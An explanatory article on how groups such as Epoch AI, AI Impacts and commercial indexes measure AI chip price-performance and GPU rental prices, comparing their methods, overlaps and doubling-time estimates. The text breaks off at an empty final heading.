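# Overlap and coordination among groups tracking hardware prices and AI progress

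## Who measures hardware prices and AI progress, and why overlap matters

Various groups publish regular measurements of what AI chips cost, how much computing power goes into AI, and how capable AI models are. These trackers include nonprofit research institutes, university projects, companies that sell market data, and government bodies. Forecasters use their numbers to judge how fast AI will advance, legislators use them to decide which models a law should cover, and traders use them to price contracts for computing power. Several trackers often measure the same quantity, and their figures sometimes disagree.

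On 23 April 2019, the freelance researcher Issa Rice posted *Degree of duplication and coordination in projects that examine computing prices* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about AI. Rice observed that more and more organisations and researchers were looking into past hardware prices, progress in AI systems, and the link between the two. He listed the efforts he knew of and asked how far they duplicated each other and how much the people behind them talked. Vipul Naik, who had suggested the question, paid him for the time it took to write. Naik had described Rice in 2018 as a freelancer who mostly did contract work for him. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, shows one comment on the post.

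One of Rice's two worries was that many groups would do a lot of work "in-house" without sharing it. They would then repeat each other's effort and learn less, because no project could build on another. He had seen a similar problem before. His *Portfolio of Issa Rice* describes a wiki on how to choose between charitable causes. He started it as a college freshman because some organisations researched the subject internally and published little, and he thought a group doing the same work in public would be very valuable. But sharing research also takes work, and few people were willing to put in much effort. The wiki made less progress than he had hoped.

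The other worry was that outsiders without time to compare methods have trouble forming any opinion when there are several separate projects and no "clear winner".

But Rice also saw some benefits in decentralisation. Separate efforts that reach the same conclusion serve as a kind of replication. And where groups differ in vision, the most competent can work without being slowed by the less competent.

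Whether duplicated work is waste or a useful check depends on things that Rice's post leaves open. If two groups keep their results in-house, the duplication doesn't help anyone else, because outsiders can't compare the results. If they publish but started from the same data, they check little more than each other's arithmetic. A clear winner would make things easier for outsiders, but if everyone came to quote it, fewer people would be able to notice its mistakes. The benefit about competence helps outsiders only if they can tell which groups are competent, and the second worry is that this is hard.

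### The groups today

Epoch AI, the largest open tracker, did not exist when Rice wrote. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models, and it became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on the computing power used in training. It now keeps databases on AI hardware, models, investment, chip clusters and data centres, and runs its own tests of new models. Its coverage is unusually broad. A single edition of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), covers a new record on its index of model capability, the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, a country-by-country map of chip imports, and a new measure of how well chips run finished models. Donors support Epoch AI, and it takes commissions from companies, nonprofits and governments. Its partners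 have included Stanford's AI Index and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

AI Impacts is the older institute. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, and by July 2022 it had received a little over $700,000 from three grant-makers, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. It did some of the first systematic work on long-run hardware prices. It is still active, but it now tracks expert opinion. In mid-April 2026 the newest post on its blog, dated 31 October 2025, was about the methods of its survey of AI researchers. The fourth round of that survey came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), with answers that AI Impacts had collected from 1,580 researchers 21 months earlier, in December 2024.

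The Stanford AI Index is an annual report that has tracked AI since 2017. A steering committee of academics and industry experts leads the report, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI now produces. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) lists topics ranging from investment and energy use to public opinion and the job market. Much of the report compiles other people's measurements. Our World in Data, a nonprofit best known for its charts on health and poverty, does the same for some AI statistics.

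METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks of known length, mostly in software. Artificial Analysis is a company that scores models for capability, speed and price. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that follows the chip industry and sells its findings to investors and technology companies. Silicon Data, Ornn and Compute Desk publish hourly prices for renting AI chips.

Governments also measure AI capability, mainly where it affects security. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute, and the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for government testing of the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned three months into the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss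 made the case for export controls*.

| Group | What it measures | Funding | Are the data open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips, training runs, data centres, model capability | Donations, commissioned work | Yes, by default |
| AI Impacts | Opinions of AI researchers; earlier, long-run computing prices | Grants | Findings free to read |
| Stanford AI Index | Yearly overview of the field, much of it from others' data | University institute and outside supporters | Report free to read |
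| Our World in Data | Charts built on others' data | Grants and donations | Yes |
| METR | Length of task that a model can complete | Donations | Results yes, most test tasks no |
| Artificial Analysis | Model capability, speed and price | Commercial | Headline scores free, detail paid |
| SemiAnalysis | Chip supply, data centres, rental prices | Commercial | Mostly paid |
| Silicon Data, Ornn, Compute Desk | Hourly rental prices of AI chips | Commercial | Mainly for clients |
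| UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | Capability, especially security risks | Taxpayers | Selected results |

Groups funded by donations mostly publish their data for free, while companies mostly sell theirs. When two open datasets overlap, anyone can compare them entry by entry and find the chip or model on which they disagree. With overlapping paid indexes, a reader who hasn't bought both can compare only the headline figures, and can see that they differ but not why.

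### The units they use

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as adding 1.5 to 2.25 or multiplying them. Chip makers rate speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

The rating depends on the *number format*, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean less precision and more speed. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at about 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers (FP32), roughly 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers (FP8). The speed a tracker records for the same chip can therefore vary thirtyfold depending on which format's rating it uses.

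These ratings are also upper limits. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that FLOP/s describes what a chip could do in theory and is a poor way to compare chips of different designs. Some figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* support this. The world's capacity for running AI agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold.

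*Price-performance* is speed per dollar, usually FLOP/s divided by the purchase price. At a round price of $25,000, an H100 gives 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP16 and 80 billion in FP8, so the choice of number format alone doubles the figure.

*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. If the quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of nine months. Older work on computing prices tends to give the time for a tenfold rise instead. Multiplying that time by 0.3 gives the doubling time, so a tenfold gain every five years is a doubling every year and a half. Many apparent disagreements between trackers shrink after this conversion.

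*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. At their full FP16 rating, 100,000 H100s would need about twelve days to perform that many operations, though real training runs fall well short of that rating.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests AI agents on practical computer tasks, and Lynch gives the success rate as 77.3% in the 2026 AI Index, up from 20% a year earlier. Some groups convert test results into other units. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. These units are easy to over-interpret. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that a 50% horizon doesn't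 mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

### Three ways in which measurements overlap

Two groups may measure the same thing independently, one may reuse the other's data, or they may measure different things under the same name. These cases can look alike to a reader, who sees two published numbers in each. AI Impacts' comparison of four older efforts to measure the price of computing includes all three.

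AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) includes two studies that put the growth of computing power per dollar since 1940 at about tenfold every five years, one by the economist William Nordhaus (2001) and the other by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014). Nordhaus took much of his data from *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by Koh and Magee, who had also taken most of their data from Moravec. The agreement between the two studies is therefore very little evidence that Moravec was right, because a mistake in his figures would have passed into both. AI Impacts put checking Moravec's data first on its list of further work because so many people had relied on them.

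In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different dataset, compiled by John McCallum, that did not appear to draw directly on Moravec. They measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and found a tenfold gain per dollar every 5.6 years, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9. Their estimate is much closer to a separate measurement, so its rough agreement with Nordhaus is stronger evidence than the exact agreement between the two studies that shared a source. Still, AI Impacts suspected that even the efforts that seemed independent ultimately drew on similar sources, and it is hard to establish from the published work how independent they are.

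Sandberg and Bostrom also show how different measurements can go by the same name. They found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in MIPS and every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s, which are doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years. Both figures describe how fast computing is getting cheaper, and they don't contradict each other. Sandberg and Bostrom's own fit suggested that FLOP/s rises a little more slowly than MIPS, as MIPS to the power 0.89. That would lengthen 5.6 years only to about 6.3, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from which machines and years each series covers.

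The fourth effort was a table on Wikipedia, which implied a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar every four years, nearly twice as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. The table listed the cheapest hardware that could reach a given speed, had only two entries from before 1990, and lacked proper citations for many of its claims. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 entry, whose price was more than ten times lower than any it had found itself. It failed and set the table aside. A reader with only the Wikipedia page would have had no reason to doubt that entry, but AI Impacts had gathered its own prices to compare it with. This is a clear case for duplicated work, and the check took only half an hour beyond the price survey AI Impacts had already done.

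Today's trackers overlap in the same ways. They use the word "compute" for several quantities that grow at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models doubles every 5.2 months and the computing power of newly sold chips every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest single data centre doubles every seven months. A headline about how fast "AI compute" is doubling could refer to any of these. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because anyone made an error, so reconciling them takes clearer labels rather than more data.

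Reuse is harder to spot, and sometimes the repeated figure has no original measurement behind it. Rice built AI Watch, a directory of people and organisations in AI safety, partly because he kept hearing that the field had only around 60 researchers and nobody who said so had a list. More often a source exists, but the figure has passed through several others since. Epoch AI's free database of chip sales relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip makers often do not disclose how many units they sell, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If a paid analyst firm agrees with Epoch AI about chip sales, an investor would want to know whether Epoch AI used that firm's estimates.

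## What AI chips cost to buy: repeated estimates of one trend

Researchers have repeatedly estimated how fast computing power per dollar grows. When Epoch AI made its own estimate in 2022, it listed five earlier ones. The doubling times in those earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, excluding some measures specific to AI work.

That range is wider than it sounds, because doublings compound. If computing per dollar doubles every T years, a dollar buys 2^(10/T) times as much computing after ten years. A doubling time of 1.5 years gives about 100 times as much, and 4.4 years gives about 5 times. Epoch AI's own figure of 2.46 years gives 17 times. So $1 billion spent on chips ten years from now might buy as much computing as $100 billion buys today, or only as much as $5 billion buys.

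Some of the gap came from mistakes, but most of it seems to come from choices about which chips to count, how to rate their speed and which price to divide by.

### From general-purpose processors to graphics chips

Nordhaus's estimate and Muehlhauser and Rieber's use much of the same data, and both show a doubling about every 1.6 years. Both are averages starting in 1940, and growth varied widely over the period. Nordhaus estimated growth of 55% a year overall, but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series grew 77% a year in the first fourteen years of this century.

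When AI Impacts reviewed these studies in 2015, it found that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's main chart seemed to be off by about seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million. This doesn't affect his growth rate, because a constant factor cancels out when one year is divided by another, but any price read from the chart would be wrong by that factor.

Most of the machines in these series were ordinary computers, but by the mid-2010s AI researchers were mainly using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that perform many calculations at once. In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether the old trend still held for the cheapest computing available, which by then meant GPUs. Using launch prices and FP32 speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, it found that speed per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That is a doubling every 3 to 4.8 years, much slower than the doubling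 every 1.2 years it had estimated for the previous quarter century.

AI Impacts then made a second estimate using Passmark, a website that tests computer parts and lists their prices. It recovered old copies of Passmark's page of best-value GPUs from an internet archive and tracked the chip at the 95th percentile of the top 50, since the very cheapest entries looked like errors. By this measure, value for money doubled every 3.7 years, within the range from the Wikipedia data.

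AI Impacts reported that its data had produced many absurd results, and that each time it had searched for the mistake until the result looked reasonable. It therefore expected the remaining errors to lean towards answers it already found believable. The same habit can make results across a whole field agree more closely than the data warrant, because groups that share no data may each keep checking until they get a number near the accepted one.

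In 2018 Median Group, a small research organisation, reported a much faster trend. Using FP32 speeds for 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs, it found a doubling time of 1.5 years. A year earlier, AI Impacts had found a doubling time two to three times as long for the same kind of chip and number format.

### Launch prices and current prices

Asya Bergal did the most to show why such estimates differ. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Bergal estimated the trend several times, using different prices and types of operation.

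Bergal collected launch prices, which makers recommend when a GPU launches, and current prices, which shops and resellers later charge. For launch prices, Bergal found the GPU with the lowest price per FLOP/s every ten days and fitted a curve through those minimums. For current prices, Bergal used 38,138 Passmark price records for 352 GPUs and excluded the cheapest 5% in each period, since they often came from one or two discounted cards.

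The type of operation matters because chip designers have to divide the space on a chip among circuits for different operations. A *fused multiply-add* multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of these steps, and in 2017 Nvidia began building circuits, called Tensor Cores, that do only this.

| Type of operation | Tenfold gain, launch prices | Tenfold gain, current prices |
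|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years | 17 years |
| FP16 | 8 years | 10 years |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years |

The choice of operation changes the estimated time almost fourfold, from 17 years to 4.5, while the choice of price changes it by a third at most. Bergal thought the fast gains in FP16 might be "catching up", as designers gave more of the chip to an operation they had neglected. Such gains end once most of the chip serves that operation, so they are a poor basis for predicting the following decade.

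Bergal tested two possible reasons why current prices gave a slower FP32 trend than launch prices. The datasets started in different years, but restricting the launch prices to 2011–2019 only lengthened their trend from 12.5 years to 13.5. Cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs in 2017 and raised prices, but the current-price trend up to the end of 2016 was still 16 years. Most of the difference remained unexplained. Bergal considered current prices closer to what people paid, so used their 17-year trend as the headline figure.

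Bergal found no GPU with a launch price below $0.03 per billion FP32 FLOP/s. To check this, AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could name one, and nobody had claimed it after two months. Bergal also compared Passmark with a larger dataset of 319,147 prices from price-comparison sites. The larger dataset contained obvious errors, such as cheap copies of a card on sale in 2014, two years before its release. It gave a tenfold gain every 12 years on its own and every 16 years when combined with Passmark.

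The Passmark prices looked roughly like a subset of the larger dataset, which Bergal took as some evidence that they were right. But the two would probably also match if both had copied prices from the same shops. The match suggests that Passmark recorded shop prices faithfully. It doesn't show what a company pays for thousands of GPUs at once, and Bergal listed that among the weaknesses of the analysis.

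The published figures also contain a small error. For FP16 before the cryptocurrency boom, Bergal gave a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold gain in about 8 years. A price that falls 14% a year takes about 15 years to fall tenfold, so one of the two numbers is wrong. AI Impacts published its spreadsheets and scripts, so a reader could find out which.

### Epoch AI merges the datasets

Epoch AI's 2022 study combined Median Group's dataset of 223 GPUs with a dataset of 413 from Sun and colleagues (2019), who had studied the energy efficiency of GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Epoch's researchers then removed 166 of the 636 entries.

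The researchers removed duplicate entries for GPUs that appeared in both datasets, then merged versions of the same product, such as Nvidia's K40c and K40d, unless their specifications differed. They also dropped everything released before 2006. Programmers could hardly use GPUs for general computing before then, so a speed in FLOP/s may not mean the same thing for those chips. The researchers also couldn't confirm most of the speeds, because only one of the 15 early GPUs on their list had a published FLOP/s figure and they couldn't tell where Median Group had got the rest.

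Another 20 GPUs had FP16 speeds about sixty times lower than their FP32 speeds, while every other GPU was at least as fast in FP16 as in FP32. The researchers suspected an error and deleted those 20 FP16 speeds. This left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

A straight line through the logarithms of FP32 speed per dollar gave a doubling every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Several checks followed:

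- The 57 GPUs that had the best FLOP/s per dollar in some month doubled every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).
- The 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13).
- The 91 GPUs with a usable FP16 speed doubled every 2.30 years (1.69 to 3.62).
- Among 1,848 GPUs with a known speed, whether or not the price was known, speed grew at about the same pace as in the main dataset. The GPUs with known prices were therefore probably not a misleading sample.

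With only 26 machine-learning GPUs in the sample, the interval runs from a 9-fold to a 90-fold gain over ten years, wide enough to span most of the disagreement in the literature. Epoch AI concluded that the faster rate for these GPUs might only reflect researchers buying better chips over time, and that a doubling time of 2.5 years was more reliable. It considered any doubling time below 2 years or above 3 implausible given the data.

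Epoch AI's trend gives about a fourfold gain in performance per dollar every five years, and its trend for speed alone is only slightly faster. These trends rule out the popular claim, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve "25x" every five years.

Epoch AI estimates that FP32 performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years across all GPUs, and every 2.95 years when only the best-value GPU at each date is counted. Bergal also counted only the best-value GPUs and got slower doubling times of 3.8 years with launch prices and 5.1 years with current prices. The datasets and periods differ, so the effects of these choices can't be added up exactly. But counting only the best-value GPUs and using current prices both seem to lengthen the doubling time, which helps explain Bergal's slower figures.

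Epoch AI was less convincing about Bergal's fastest result, for fused multiply-adds. It suspected that following the best chip at each date had left Bergal with only nine data points, too few for a reliable rate. That may well be right, but Epoch AI compared the result with ordinary FP16, for which Bergal had found a doubling every 3 years. Epoch AI's own interval for FP16, based on 91 GPUs, includes both 3 years and the 1.8 years it attributed to Bergal's multiply-add trend, so it couldn't reject either.

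Some of Bergal's figures are also different in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI lists a tenfold gain every 14.7 years for FP32 and every 6.1 years for fused multiply-adds, while AI Impacts' headline figures are 17 and 5 years. Both give 10 years for FP16. The upper end of the literature's range of doubling times is therefore 4.4 years using Epoch AI's table and 5.1 years using Bergal's figures. Over ten years the difference is small, a 5-fold gain against a 4-fold one, but people who quote the range will usually have taken it from the table.

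The most useful result of the merger may be a correction mentioned in a footnote. While working with Median Group's estimates, Epoch AI's researchers found problems and told Median Group, which corrected them. The footnote doesn't describe the problems, so a reader can't tell how much they affected the 1.5-year figure. Still, people hope that overlapping work will catch errors, and these came to light because a second group had to look closely at the estimates to use them for its own purposes.

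The next group couldn't do the same for Epoch AI. According to a second footnote, Epoch AI was unable to publish its data, though it did publish the code that drew the charts. Outsiders could see how the researchers had processed the data on 470 GPUs but not which prices they had used. The merged estimate also isn't independent of Median Group's, since up to 223 of the 470 GPUs came from Median Group. Readers can learn about methods and corrections from the disagreement between the two estimates, but little about whether the original prices were right.

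One of the researchers later raised a different concern about the study, writing that its FP32 result was accurate in a narrow sense but that FP32 was the wrong thing to measure for modern machine learning, and that the team had known it. People without a background in the field might have concluded that hardware was improving more slowly than it was. The study had used FP32 because that format had the most data and because the FP16 trend looked similar. But neither trend included the Tensor Cores, which were becoming the most important part of the chip. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* later put the gain from switching from FP32 to FP16 on Tensor Cores at tenfold, on top of the ordinary growth in speed.

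### Weighing chips by what buyers spend

Epoch AI then built its own database, which now covers over 180 AI chips. Epoch AI takes the chips' speeds from makers' datasheets and fills in launch prices from news coverage and price archives. Anyone can download the database, which removes the main weakness of the 2022 study. Epoch AI concluded from this data that leading AI chips were becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the figure in the title of Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. At that rate, cost-effectiveness doubles every 2.6 years, close to the 2022 result.

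To compare leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own server with eight GPUs, by eight. This is closer to a buyer's full cost than the price of a bare GPU, because the buyer also needs the server and the cables between the chips. Epoch AI adjusted the prices for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

In 2026 it changed nearly every part of the method. Epoch AI now calculates, for each quarter since the start of 2023, the combined performance of all the AI chips sold divided by the money that buyers spent on them:

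performance per dollar in quarter Q = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i runs over 24 types of chip, and the units are those sold in that quarter. TPP stands for *total processing performance*, a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's FP16 speed times 16 and its FP8 speed times 8 both come to about 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so the choice between the two formats no longer changes the result. Its FP32 speed times 32 is only about a seventh as much, because the FP32 rating doesn't include the Tensor Cores.

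At $26,000, an H100 gives about 600 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. The average for all chips sold rose from 560 billion in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI also gives this growth rate on its dashboard of 5 November 2026.

The doubling time of 1.7 years lies outside the range that Epoch AI called plausible in 2022. The two results are compatible because they measure different things over different years, but someone who saw only the headline figures could easily conclude that progress in chips had sped up.

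The formula weights chips by how much buyers spend on them, so the average changes when buyers switch chips. The average rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, when most of the money was going to the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. A method based on launch dates would date this gain to Blackwell's release, while the 2026 method spreads it over the quarters in which the chips sold.

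Things other than technology can also move the average. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar by this measure. It accounted for a tenth of all spending in the first quarter of 2025. The United States tightened its export controls on the H20 that April, and by the last quarter the chip had disappeared from the figures. Recalculating the first quarter without it raises the average by about 9%. Part of the improvement in 2025 therefore came from the exit of a poor-value chip, to which American export policy contributed.

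The treatment of prices is more open to argument. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, which sell chips to outside customers, Epoch AI uses estimates of what those customers paid. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centres, so there is no sale price, and Epoch AI instead uses what each company pays its manufacturing partners. It estimates Google's cost from a model of the chip's components, plus a profit margin for Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google.

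This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like very good value. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on a scale where the H100 is 1, and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38. Nvidia's newest chip in the data, the GB300, scored 2.33. Epoch AI acknowledges that an outside buyer would probably get much less value from a TPU than its score suggests, because Google would add a margin.

There is a case for this method, because Epoch AI wants to measure what computing power costs its owner, and Google gets its chips for less than Nvidia's customers pay. But the resulting average depends on both how good the chips are and how much profit the seller makes, so it would rise if Google's share of the world's chips grew, even if no chip changed.

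So far the effect is modest. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for about 5% of spending and 11% of performance in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving both out lowers that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 6%. The published figures don't show the full effect because they group Google's other TPUs with AMD's and Huawei's chips. The effect will probably become easier to judge, since Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, which should produce real prices.

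The estimates for Google's chips can also shift a lot when Epoch AI revises its model. Epoch AI reported that one revision, which assumed Google had moved to its better chips sooner, gave 36% more computing power from TPUs at only 2.73% higher total cost. Estimated performance per dollar for TPUs therefore rose by about a third, although no chip or price had changed. Since Google publishes neither the volumes nor the cost of its purchases, a second group's own estimate of them would be valuable, while repeating the sums with Nvidia's published speeds would add little.

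The interval of 36% to 66% doesn't seem to cover this kind of error. Epoch AI got it by resampling its twelve quarterly values, which measures how much they scatter around the trend. If every TPU price were too low by the same proportion, the scatter would hardly change. Even without that error, the interval is wide enough that over ten years it would imply a gain of anywhere from 22-fold to 160-fold, and three years of data are too few to justify extending the trend that far.

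Adjusting for inflation changes these estimates only modestly. Epoch AI's 2026 trend is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment. Its 2022 study describes no inflation adjustment, and adding one at 2% inflation a year would shorten the doubling time from 2.46 years to about 2.3.

The table converts the main estimates to the same units. The ten-year gain is what each trend would give if it continued.

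| Estimate | Chips counted | Measure of speed | Doubling time | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Computers since 1940 | Standard operations, close to MIPS | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | Computers since 1940 | MIPS | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, launch prices | FP32 | 3.0–4.8 years | 4- to 10-fold |
| Median Group, 2018 | 223 GPUs | FP32 | 1.5 years | 100-fold |
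| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, launch prices | FP32 | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value GPUs, current prices | FP32 | 5.1 years | 4-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | FP32 | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | FLOP/s | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All chips sold, weighted by spending | Total processing performance | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

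### Several trends from one database

Epoch AI still publishes the slower trend next to the new one. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated on 18 November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell continues the pattern. Its dashboard, updated on 5 November, shows a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. Over ten years, the slower trend would give a 16-fold gain and the faster one a 54-fold gain.

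The estimates probably differ because measures that include Tensor Cores and low-precision formats give faster growth than measures that don't, whatever the period. The different periods could also explain the gap if progress had sped up after 2023, but two comparisons of single chips suggest that the fast rate is older. In the November overview, the H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, which is a doubling every 1.5 years. By the 2026 method, the GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, though, and Nvidia's flagships may have improved faster than other chips.

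Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives another version of the trend, but it takes its chip data from Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a second measurement of the chips. It makes different choices, using launch prices in 2024 dollars and speeds in FP32, and counting only GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs. Each GPU must have been used to train a model with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or have been designed for machine learning.

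Our World in Data has changed its description of this series. In October 2025 it said the speeds came from AI-specific benchmark tests, which implied that they were measured. By March 2026 it described them as theoretical peak speeds in FP32 and added that AI developers usually train models in faster, less precise formats. The data had last changed on 10 October 2025, before either description.

The choice of FP32 greatly affects estimates of Blackwell's performance per dollar. Epoch AI lists the FP32 speed of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, as 80 trillion FLOP/s, against 67 trillion for the H100. It puts the price of a GB300 at about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in 2025 dollars, or roughly $42,000 if consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. A buyer who moved from the H100 to the GB300 therefore got about a quarter less FP32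 speed per dollar, but 2.3 times as much total processing performance per dollar.

Both results are valid, but they answer different questions. The FP32 trend is not much use for measuring how quickly AI computing is getting cheaper, because companies hardly train large models in FP32 any more. An FP32 series still suits long comparisons, because older GPUs have FP32 ratings and often lack the others. After 2022, though, it mostly reflects Nvidia's focus on other number formats.

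Total processing performance has the opposite weakness. It measures peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a trained model runs. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that includes both, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists it alongside the sales and hardware databases. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as its capacity in 8-bit operations. Both measures cover the same chips and the same spending, so a price-performance series based on the new index would have grown more by the same factor.

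## What AI chips cost to rent: competing price indexes

Many AI companies rent chips instead of buying them. Several companies publish price indexes for these rentals, and their March 2026 figures for an H100 ranged from about $2.35 to about $3.50 an hour. At $2.35 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $20,600, compared with around $26,000 to buy one, though the rent also covers the server and power.

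Part of that gap comes from differences in the type of rental. *On-demand* customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. *Spot* customers rent spare capacity at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can usually take it back at short notice. *Contract* customers reserve chips for months or years. Contracts make up most of the rental market by value, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Buyers and sellers negotiate them privately, so the prices that are easiest to collect cover the smaller part of the market.

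### How each company builds its index

Silicon Data works mostly from listed prices. When it launched its daily H100 index in May 2025, it cited 3.5 million price records from rental platforms (Silicon Data, 2025). *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, describes an index built from listings by clouds, brokers and marketplaces, with outliers and short-lived distortions filtered out. According to *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026), some of the data come from Compute Exchange, a marketplace with the same chief executive as Silicon Data. Silicon Data separates neoclouds from hyperscalers, which makes sense because their prices differ so much. The guide gives about $2.60 an hour for an H100 from a neocloud and about $7.40 from a hyperscaler.

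BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026) describes Ornn's Compute Price Index as transaction-based. According to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), the planned futures on the index will follow live-traded spot prices. A trade is better evidence than a listing because somebody has paid the price. But if few trades take place in a day, one or two unusual ones can move the average a lot.

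Compute Desk has published an on-demand price series and, more recently, daily indexes for reserved capacity, one per chip model. It builds the reserved indexes from verified private bulk deals for chips (Compute Desk, 2026). Its founder, Andrawes Bahou, argues that most computing power is traded through such deals.

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 price series. For its one-year contract price, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against completed deals, including a few that it arranges itself. Its other series is an hourly composite of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces. According to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis uses one price per provider per hour and gives hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible price jumps and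 temporarily reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing. For the H100, it also blends in survey data on contract prices.

| Index | Where the prices come from | Type of rental | Futures market that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Mostly listings | On demand | CME |
| Ornn | Trades | Spot | ICE |
| Compute Desk, reserved | Private deals | Bulk reserved capacity | PM MTF, an EU venue |
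| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey | One-year contract | – |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Collected prices, plus a survey for the H100 | Mixed | – |

The machines for rent also range from a single H100 to clusters of hundreds, with fast or slow connections between the chips. Spheron, which found H200 chips in India for one of Compute Desk's buyers, advertised the deal partly on its network bandwidth, because most Indian operators cap theirs at 100 megabits per second. An index has to adjust for such differences or cover only one kind of machine. Silicon Data converts a wide range of H100 configurations to a common standard. SemiAnalysis separates rentals by length in its survey, but it doesn't disclose the weights in its composite.

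### What a fully written-out rule looks like

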